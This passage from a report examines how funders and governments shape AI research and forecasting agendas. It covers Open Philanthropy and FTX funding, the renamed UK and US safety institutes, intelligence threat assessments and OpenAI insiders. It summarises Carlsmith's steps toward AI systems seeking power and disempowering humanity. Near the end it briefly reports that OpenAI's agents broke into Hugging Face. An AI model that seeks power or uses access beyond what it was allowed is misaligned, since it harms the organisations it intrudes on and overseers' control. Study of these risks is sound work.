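| Needs company data or models | Many under either explanation | Many under comparative advantage, few under an agenda effect |
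| Outsiders can study it equally well | Few under comparative advantage, many under an agenda effect | Few under either explanation |

Studying how months of chatbot use affect people requires company data, and the findings could hurt the company. Companies published only six papers on persuasion, addiction and similar behaviour, the same share as universities despite having better data. Outsiders can test public models for hallucinations, and reducing them helps companies' sales. On hallucinations, companies published twice the universities' share. Both results lean towards an agenda effect, but they are based on about 30 company papers. Companies may also simply be better placed to fix hallucinations because they can retrain their models.

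A proper test would need people to sort the subjects without knowing who had published on them, and companies to list their unpublished projects. Companies could also give several university teams the same usage records. If studies of harm to users soon followed, lack of data had probably been a major obstacle. If the teams still wrote mainly about alignment, their own interests or their funders' priorities would be a likelier explanation.

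## Forecasting questions: who commissions AI forecasts and what they ask

Researchers can publish only on subjects they have found a way to study, but anyone can write a forecasting question before there is any data to answer it. A set of forecasting questions therefore shows what somebody wanted to know more directly than a count of papers does. Most large forecasting projects still need a funder, and in AI it is often the same foundation.

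### Who paid for the main forecasts

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has supported most of the best-known projects. It helped fund the expert panel LEAP and, with the Musk Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes how 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute a $75,000 prize for its account of the tournament.

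AI Impacts, a small research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) records a $345,000 grant, recommended by Open Philanthropy, for one survey. Open Philanthropy also lists $620,000 for the group's general costs in 2023.

Epoch AI depends even more on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, and those from Coefficient Giving had reached about $47.8 million by October 2026. The other gifts with stated amounts come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient supplied roughly 95% of the stated total. Most of Coefficient's money was for general support, which left Epoch free to choose its questions, but $2.74 million was for a public tracker of data centres. Epoch has also worked for or with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It considers whether it will have full editorial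 independence before accepting a partner. It invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that any gains would come when its work mattered most.

Other donors backed the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems soon take over AI research. The group reported $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors, which it received after publishing the scenario (AI Futures Project, 2025). It describes itself as funded entirely by donations and grants, without naming the donors. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published an earlier AI scenario in 2021, so donors already knew his views, which suggests that they chose to fund a forecaster whose views they favored.

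Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, can propose questions, which limits any one funder's control. A funder can still pay for a particular set of questions. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* describes a 2022 grant for questions about 30 measures of human progress.

Projects funded by Open Philanthropy have produced very different estimates of the risk from AI. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, with no deadline. These differences, and especially the superforecasters' low estimate, give little sign that the funder influenced the answers, although all three groups were answering a question that mattered a great deal to it.

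### The funder's own forecasts

Open Philanthropy has also made its own forecasts. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, estimated when transformative AI would arrive. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Her comparisons ranged from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, to that performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹. She spread her probabilities over these and several comparisons in between, then calculated when somebody could afford the training as chips became cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. Her median date was about 2050, and she gave roughly a 15% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036.

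In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, had already given at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which is close to Cotra's figure for 2036. A yes-man of the kind Prendergast describes would have produced a similar figure, but so would an honest analyst with a well-informed boss. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to an earlier date, about 2040.

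Cotra's original forecast now looks too slow. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two or three years, but Epoch later estimated that this took about eight months for language models. Outside experts have not expected such systems any sooner than she did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it came this century. The definitions differ, since LEAP's AGI must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Even so, there is no sign that Cotra exaggerated how fast AI would progress to suit a funder worried about it.

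In 2021 her colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps were true.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build capable AI systems that make and carry out plans | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
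| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. AI agents now carry out long projects with little help, so the first step looks much more likely than 65%. Raising it to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would bring the total to about 8%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the later steps, and AI's recent progress is much weaker evidence about them. Open Philanthropy published reviews of the report with estimates ranging from far below 1% to more than 70%, which it would have had little reason to do if it were looking only for support.

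The in-house reports influenced which questions came next. In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid outside researchers to write several hundred forecasting questions about AI. Fourteen of them were about what value to use for a particular number in Cotra's model.

### Paying people to disagree

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views on AI. It published the estimates it wanted people to challenge, including a 15% chance that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe through losing control of AGI, if AGI arrived by 2070. An argument that moved this estimate below 3% or above 75% could win the largest prize.

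Paying people to change the client's opinion reversed the reward in Prendergast's model. It also gave them, like Kim and Ryu's expert, a reason to exaggerate their disagreement. FTX collapsed in November, before the fund had chosen any winners, so nobody learned how well the approach would have worked.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six essays. One of the two top prizes went to economists who argued that interest rates showed no sign of investors expecting transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to a critic of a popular analogy between AI training and human evolution. Most of the winners argued that the danger was smaller or further away than many in the field believed. The foundation had paid for serious criticism of its own premises, though the prizes were very small compared with its grants.

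But entrants had to address either how likely AGI was by 2043 or how likely an existential catastrophe was if AGI arrived by 2070. An economist who thought falling wages were the more urgent problem could have won only by connecting them to one of those questions. A funder that pays for disagreement can keep its own opinion from influencing the findings and still decide which questions get studied.

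### What the questions are about

The table sorts two sets of questions by the outcome that a forecaster had to estimate, with each question in one group. The first set is the 146 questions rated most important in Open Philanthropy's 2023 list, including four templates for judging research programmes. The list also marks questions that would suit a forecasting tournament. The second set is the 31 questions whose results the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted in its summaries of six LEAP surveys from 2025 and 2026.

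| Subject | Open Philanthropy's list | Of these, suited to a tournament | LEAP summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capabilities, computing power and who leads | 27 | 12 | 12 |
| Harm from AI and warning signs of it | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Economic effects and adoption | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Effects on users and society | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| AI companies' conduct | 26 | 16 | 0 |
| Military use, seizure of power and misuse by states | 5 | 1 | 1 |
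| Policies that governments might adopt | 30 | 27 | 1 |
| Effects of policies | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Safety research and opinions about risk | 25 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 146 | 75 | 31 |

Some questions could fit another category. For instance, the table counts the number of patents for AI-generated designs as an economic effect, but it also measures capability. The zeros in the last column are less certain than those in the others, because each summary covers only highlights and the table omits several surveys, including one on security and geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes another omitted survey, on AI's possible benefits.

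None of the 146 questions on Open Philanthropy's list concerns discrimination, users' mental health or their relationships. A few of the lower-rated questions come closer, but their main concern is something else. One is about how much a government database of harms from deployed AI would reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and another is about how much a ruling against training AI on copyrighted text would reduce it. The foundation made the list to get better models of AI progress, which partly explains the omission.

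The list also contains at least 30 questions about what a given sum of money would achieve, such as how much spending $5 million on lobbying would raise the chance of a law to slow AI. Many of these are questions that only someone with millions to spend would need answered.

LEAP has the same main funder but covers a different mix of subjects. Its experts forecast how many adults would use AI for companionship every day, and 68% expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The institute designed the panel to inform policymakers and the public, so the intended readers may have influenced its questions more than the funder did. Panellists also had some influence on the questions. The institute explained in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* that it had asked them to name things such as AI's cognitive limitations, then turned the most common answers into a question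 for the next survey.

A funder's interest in a subject doesn't guarantee a public forecast. Open Philanthropy paid for 26 high-priority questions about company conduct, but none appears in these LEAP summaries.

### Whether the missing questions could be settled

Forecasters may leave out some questions because nobody could be certain of the outcome. The 2023 list supports this explanation for questions about harm, because its writers marked only three of 15 as suitable for a tournament. It doesn't support the explanation for questions about company conduct, because they marked 16 of 26 as suitable. For example, anyone could check whether a leading company had published one of its own risk assessments.

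Vague questions can often be made precise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defined a major harm event as one in which AI caused at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050. The survey measured cybercrime by the losses reported to the FBI, and the spread of authoritarian rule by a published index. It also asked about a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progressed rapidly by 2030, and 2% if progress was slow. The shortage of such questions in LEAP's first surveys was therefore at least partly due to timing.

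Precise rules can exclude events that seem to fit the question. The survey asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after it closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

Another method is to let the panel vote on the answer, as LEAP plans to do on whether AGI exists. In an earlier question, LEAP asked respondents to predict which description of AI progress panellists would choose in 2030. The blogger titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that many respondents had probably misread it. Someone can expect rapid progress and still doubt that most panellists will call it rapid. The institute corrected its description of the question but maintained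 that its main findings were unaffected.

Some questions look impossible to settle only because nobody has paid for the data. The 2023 list described the share of American work hours spent interacting with AI as too hard to resolve. LEAP later asked about the share of hours that generative AI assisted. The rule for settling that question, reproduced in Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, relies on a future edition of a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis or a similar one. LEAP also used FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch developed with OpenAI's support. A company can therefore make a capability question easier to ask by paying for the test used to settle it.

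Forecasters could also answer clear questions about harm to users, such as whether an American court will hold a chatbot company liable by 2030 for a user's suicide, or whether a regulator will fine an employer for using a biased hiring program. These questions would measure legal outcomes rather than the harm itself, but court rulings and fines are public.

The effects of policies are harder to forecast because a law either passes or doesn't, and nobody can observe the alternative. LEAP already deals with a similar difficulty by asking for two forecasts. Its median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. Forecasters could likewise estimate losses with and without a law requiring banks to refund victims of AI-assisted fraud. They could check only one of the two forecasts, and the difference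 between them might not be the law's effect, since a government may pass such a law because fraud is already rising. Both drawbacks also apply to the slow and rapid scenarios, which the institute still found worth asking about.

People's opinions of policies are easier to collect than forecasts of how well those policies would work. In research funded by Open Philanthropy, Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that economic experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. A government choosing between these measures would still need to know how effective each was likely to be.

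### Forecasts from AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compared a survey of its staff with one of the American public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and confidence in future products helps to justify a high share price. Many of the staff hold shares. The finding also supports Anthropic's argument that governments should prepare for powerful AI.

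The staff may also know more, since they see models before anyone else does. Outside experts have tended to expect too little of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, LEAP's median expert in late 2025 expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although on a set of only about 15 problems. The median expert in another early survey gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026.

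OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, reported how well the company's base models had predicted unseen text over time. It suggested that AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining, the early stage of training that produces these models, as soon as 2027. OpenAI was trying to raise money at the time, so it too had a reason to encourage high expectations. But it also released data that METR used to calculate that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

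Both companies published forecasts on a subject where optimism helps them raise money. They could also use their records to forecast how many users will become dependent on a chatbot, or how many jobs their largest customers will cut, but those forecasts could be more awkward to publish. As with Exxon's climate projections, outsiders can't tell from a company's public statements alone what it expects.

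### When AI makes the forecasts

LEAP's main grant works out at about $45,000 for each monthly survey over two years. An AI system can produce a forecast for a tiny fraction of that, and its accuracy is approaching that of the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) compares AI systems with people by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. By October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. In a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026, a system built on an Anthropic model came 33rd of 1,130 entrants. It also came 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions, so many of the most active human forecasters were still ahead of it.

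The people who sell and study forecasts have their own interests in how AI compares with superforecasters. LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound more confident in AI than the full report did.

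AI forecasts are cheap enough to cover questions that would not justify paying for a survey of experts. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, includes predictions and written reasoning from three AI systems. The systems also forecast events beyond the six that experts had answered questions about. A charity worried about biased hiring software could get a forecast without persuading a foundation to pay for an expert panel.

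Cheap forecasts also make it easier to select a convenient answer. A company could put the same question to 20 systems, or word it in 20 ways, and publish only the result it liked. The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model does much the same with small experiments. Registering the wording and the systems in advance would make such selective publication harder. The companies whose conduct people want to forecast also build many of the underlying models, which could have learned to make forecasts that favor their makers. Michaely and Womack's test of stockbrokers could be adapted to look for such a bias.

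Finding out what happened costs just as much when the forecast is cheap. An AI system can predict how many teenagers will be emotionally dependent on chatbots in 2030, but someone will have to pay for a survey of teenagers to check the prediction.

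## Before and after: what happened when a funder changed its mind or left

Studying an organisation before and after a change of funder isolates the funder's influence better than comparing companies with universities. The organisation keeps its subject and much of its staff, while its funders' priorities may change within months. If its agenda then moves towards the new priorities, the new funder is the most likely reason.

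Other things usually change along with the funder. Incoming governments often cut budgets and replace managers, and AI keeps advancing. But a general budget cut should also shrink the work the new funder likes, and new evidence should also persuade researchers with other funders.

### Britain drops bias

When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme. A Labour government took over in July 2024. In February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute.

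In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications. He named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a new team to study criminal misuse. He said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". He kept the possibility that AI models might become dangerous without people directing them, a subject that has little to do with criminals or foreign enemies.

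Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute's later publications mostly support him, except on bias. In 2025 its researchers and their academic partners published an experiment in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with language models. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, a finding that bears on misinformation, which was part of Sunak's original remit. The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covered people's use of chatbots for emotional support. The institute also launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control.

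Kyle wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, through work on AI assurance and a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The competition had opened in 2023 with up to £400,000 in grants. The institute's budget is about $80 million a year, judging by a comparison in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Even counting the assurance work, the programmes now responsible for bias probably had much less money than the institute.

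New evidence partly explains the decision. Kyle pointed to a clear rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security, which is a good reason to spend more on security. It is a weaker reason to exclude bias by name, because nothing had made bias less of a problem. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body with its own funding, was "deeply concerned" by the decision and cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Still, covering fewer subjects may help an institute with limited staff do better work.

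Kyle also wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, but he cited no survey. Birtwistle thought neglecting bias might turn the public against AI. The government may also have made the change to please the United States, which would explain the timing. In the week of the renaming, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international statement on AI at a summit in Paris, though the government gave other reasons for refusing, including a lack of practical clarity in the text.

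Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed the possibility that the UK AI Security Institute would investigate the risks of military AI, given its partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. But she warned that superficial checks made in the name of security could approve systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluations kept separate from partnerships with industry.

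### The American institute changes its name and its tasks

The American AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Under President Joe Biden, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to study how to evaluate their models' capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. NIST said the institute would also work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

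President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and by March NIST had issued a new agreement to the outside scientists who worked with the institute. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, which reproduces a Wired report, NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners. It also removed work on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from, and asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

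In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that censorship and regulation had been presented as national security measures. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the center's new tasks. The table compares the British institute's priorities with these tasks and with the new partners' agreement.

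| Subject | Britain, from February 2025 | United States, from spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or unfair AI | Left to other programmes | "Fairness" removed; "ideological bias" added |
| Misinformation and fake content | No focus on freedom of speech | Labelling and tracing removed |
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Central | Central |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | New team | Not listed |
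| Models acting dangerously on their own | Kept | Not listed, except for covert behaviour in adversaries' systems |
| Foreign AI systems | To be tested like any others | A major task |
| Foreign regulation of American AI | Not applicable | To be resisted where "burdensome and unnecessary" |

The center's later work followed the new list. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which included a test of how often they repeated misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese government. The center could evidently still study misleading content when it came from a rival country.

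Budget cuts are the main rival explanation for the center's diminished role. Fortune (2025) relayed reports in February that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, or about 15%. Cuts that large could have left the institute unable to do much. But they would not explain why NIST deleted particular words from an agreement and added others, or why the center gained new work on foreign competition.

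NIST also ran a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that advised on measuring AI safety. In 2026 it dropped "safety" from the consortium's name. NIST said the change reflected wider goals, including innovation and adoption, and would help carry out Trump's AI plan (The National, 2026). However, one of the six new working groups covers the bias and limitations of generative tools, so dropping a word from a title or an agreement doesn't always end the work. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* adds that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so outsiders can't compare its work before and after the change.

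The same problem now affects the center itself. By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on AI safety had stopped. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the connection might bring the center more money and attention.

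Disorganisation could explain the silence as well as pressure could. The center had lost two directors since April, one of them within days of being hired, and had a budget of only $10 million a year. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had asked policymakers to increase the center's funding, which is some evidence against the idea that AI companies simply wanted a weak evaluator.

### Grants on misinformation

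Cancelled grants show the new government's wishes more directly. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, announced that it would end awards that did not match its priorities. It said it would not support research on combating misinformation or disinformation if that research could be used to restrict protected speech. The foundation's reasoning closely followed an order against federal censorship that Trump had signed on his first day back in office.

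The foundation cancelled about 400 grants in the first round and more than 1,000 within a few weeks. Those totals greatly overstate the loss to misinformation research, because many of the grants concerned diversity in science. The part of that loss that concerned AI was smaller still. Some of these projects might have lost their money anyway, because the administration also wanted to shrink the foundation's budget. But officials published a list of subjects they no longer wanted studied, which they rarely do. That announcement is good evidence of an agenda effect, though the totals don't measure its size.

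The grant cancellations were part of a wider retreat. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes how Republicans and the Trump administration pressed social media companies to stop moderating content, forced universities to end monitoring programmes, and closed a State Department office that worked on foreign propaganda. They argued that such work had become a way to censor Americans. People who accept that argument may think the cancellations corrected an earlier agenda effect, in which Biden's government funded work that suited its politics.

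### Three threat assessments

American law requires the intelligence agencies to give Congress a public assessment of worldwide threats every year. Successive editions are unusually easy to compare because their purpose and intended readers stay the same. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2024) published one under Biden. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) used information up to 18 March, about eight weeks after Trump took office. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) prepared the next one after Trump's appointees had been in charge for a year.

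| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of AI | Part of a section on disruptive technology | Mainly under China and Russia | A section of its own |
| Disinformation made with AI | "Rampant deepfakes and misinformation"; Russian deepfakes; Chinese experiments | Chinese fake news anchors; Russian deepfakes | None |
| Repression of critics abroad | A section of its own, with generative AI as a likely tool | No section | No section |
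| Other AI themes | Economic gains, surveillance, new weapons | China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Rivalry with China, use in combat, human control |

The 2026 text uses the word "disinformation" only once, in a list of methods Russia uses short of war, and does not connect it to AI. It mentions that generative AI can produce realistic video and audio, but only to explain why the technology has attracted so much interest.

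Defense One drew attention to the gap but understated how much the 2025 edition had contained. That edition said Russia used deepfakes to spread misinformation, run influence operations and stoke fear, whereas the article said it mentioned them without describing their purpose. The 2025 edition also predicted that China's army would use language models to create fake news and imitate people. The topic of AI disinformation therefore disappeared from the report between 2025 and 2026, and the section on repression had gone a year earlier.

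The removal of the repression section may have had little to do with AI. The 2025 report was organised by country and type of enemy, and it dropped a group of sections on worldwide problems, including repression, climate change and health. But the 2026 report brought back sections organised by subject, including cyberattacks and space, without restoring the one on repression.

The omission of disinformation is harder to explain innocently. The threat had not obviously faded. In the week the 2026 assessment appeared, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". The 2024 assessment had warned of foreign interference in that year's presidential election, and in March 2026 the congressional elections were eight months away. The 2026 writers may have thought disinformation less urgent than the war with Iran, which had begun in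 late February, but they still covered icebreakers in the Arctic.

The 2026 authors wrote that it was "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". They warned that the risks of AI autonomy had to be addressed through careful engineering before the armed forces and intelligence agencies deployed it widely. The administration disliked the phrase "AI safety", but the subject evidently still appeared in its intelligence. The warning is brief, however, and the authors did not discuss how people might lose control or how likely that was.

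Analysts had reason to be careful about what they wrote. In 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which combines the agencies' views and prepares the annual assessment, concluded that the Venezuelan government did not control the gang Tren de Aragua. Trump had claimed the opposite to justify deporting people. According to Axios, the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, asked for "some rewriting" so that the document could not be used against Gabbard or Trump. Gabbard dismissed the council's acting heads and required that she or a deputy approve its reports. One official told Axios that reports had slowed to "a trickle".

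Gabbard's office replied that such reviews were standard practice, meant to remove political bias. A former council member had never heard of leaders intervening to that extent. The request for rewriting comes close to the written demands that Rovner found rare in earlier disputes, but it shows pressure over Venezuela, not AI. Without drafts of the 2026 assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether a superior removed a passage on AI disinformation or analysts never wrote one.

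There may also have been fewer people to write it. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that she was breaking up the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which monitored foreign attempts to sway American opinion. The reasons given in ODNI's *Fact Sheet* are that other offices already did the work and that the previous administration had used the center to suppress free speech. The change would save at least $7 million a year, or 1% of the $700 million that Gabbard expected to save through her whole reorganisation, so saving money was at most a minor reason.

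### Offices that studied the distant future

The same reorganisation closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote a public report called *Global Trends* every four years. Each report covered about the next two decades, on subjects from migration to pandemics. The 2021 edition discussed how AI might affect jobs, surveillance and war.

Gabbard's team rejected the group's draft of the 2025 edition. Her office said the draft violated professional standards "in an effort to propagate a political agenda" that ran counter to the president's national security priorities. The draft may have violated professional standards, and a director should refuse to publish careless analysis. But conflict with the current president's priorities is an odd reason to reject a forecast, because events 20 years away may not fit those priorities. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking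 decades-old precedent* gives the critics' account. Former officials told The New York Times that findings on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever pursued a political agenda.

The draft would largely settle the question, but Gabbard's office has not published it. Her fact sheet gives no example of a faulty method or a partisan passage, and no estimate of the savings from closing the group. The stated reason for the closure was the content of the forecast, so this is a clearer case of a funder's influence than the changes at NIST. It is weaker evidence about AI because nobody has publicly described what the draft contained on that subject.

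Gabbard also told the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research that intelligence agencies might use, to solve near-term problems instead of investing in long-term concepts. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA had funded the forecasting tournament that first identified superforecasters. The tournament took years to produce benefits, and IARPA might well have rejected it under a strict test of immediate usefulness.

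The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment looked even further ahead, 20 to 30 years. Andrew Marshall, who had earlier argued that policymakers should have more say over intelligence topics, ran it from 1973 to 2015. In March 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, abolished the office, reassigned its staff and cancelled its contracts, many of which probably supported think tanks in Washington. His memo also asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild it in a way "consistent with" his priorities, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. The Pentagon later revived the office.

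Concerns about waste are a plausible reason to close the office or audit its contracts, but they don't explain why its replacement had to match Hegseth's priorities. Five weeks before the memo, Senator Charles Grassley had asked whether the office was still necessary and complained that it was misusing public money.

A defense secretary before Hegseth had also wanted something different from the office. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that Marshall's successor got the job partly because Ashton Carter, President Barack Obama's defense secretary at the time, wanted more work on near-term threats. Politicians of both parties seem to prefer answers they can use before they leave office. The office's studies are classified, so the public can't check how its questions changed under either secretary.

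### When FTX collapsed

In each of these government cases, the new funder had opinions about the work, whereas FTX's collapse removed a funder for reasons unrelated to AI. The cryptocurrency exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers rushed to withdraw money it didn't have. The staff of its philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants.

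By the end of June 2022, about four months after its launch, the fund had reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million across all its subjects, including AI, biological threats and forecasting. Recipients who had hired staff or left jobs because they had been promised money suddenly had no income. Money already paid was also at some risk, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes reclaim its gifts. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, decided to return $1.25 million.

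Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost funding from FTX, but it also paused most new commitments on AI and other catastrophic risks while it decided how much to raise its standards for grants. It expected more requests than before, and its main donors' shares in Meta had fallen sharply that year. Some projects that FTX would have funded must therefore have gone unfunded, but the FTX fund's published grants list only what it had promised, so we can't tell from them which projects ended.

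The questions FTX had funded fared better than some of its projects. Within weeks of FTX's collapse, Open Philanthropy announced its 2023 essay contest, on questions much like those in FTX's contest but with far smaller prizes. A researcher whose subject had appealed only to FTX would have had a harder time finding a new funder. The field also became more dependent on a single foundation, one that shared many of FTX's views.

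OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX collapsed. Public interest in AI rose enormously, and governments and new donors soon began paying for research on its risks. Nobody can tell how much of the work FTX had supported would have recovered without this new interest and funding.

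## Accounts from inside: access, redaction and dismissal

Comparing an organisation before and after a change of funder can show that its agenda changed, but often not who changed it or why. People inside AI companies sometimes know, and their accounts may reveal how influence worked in one case and what the people exerting it wanted. These accounts can't show how often it happens, because researchers who publish without trouble have little reason to call a reporter, and many unhappy ones want to keep their jobs.

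### Publishing research at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI before he led the AI Futures Project, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said the company's communications and lobbying teams had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

In December 2025 Wired reported a similar complaint about economic research at OpenAI. Four people familiar with the matter said the company had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief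 strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but also build solutions, because it was the one putting AI into the world. A spokesman said OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist.

The spokesman's reply doesn't contradict the complaint, because a team can grow and still avoid certain results. But most of the sources were anonymous, and without the unpublished drafts, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held back good or weak research.

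Contracts also affect who speaks. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to cancel the shares of people who left without promising not to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company had never cancelled anyone's shares and should never have had such a clause.

### Three dismissals

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager.

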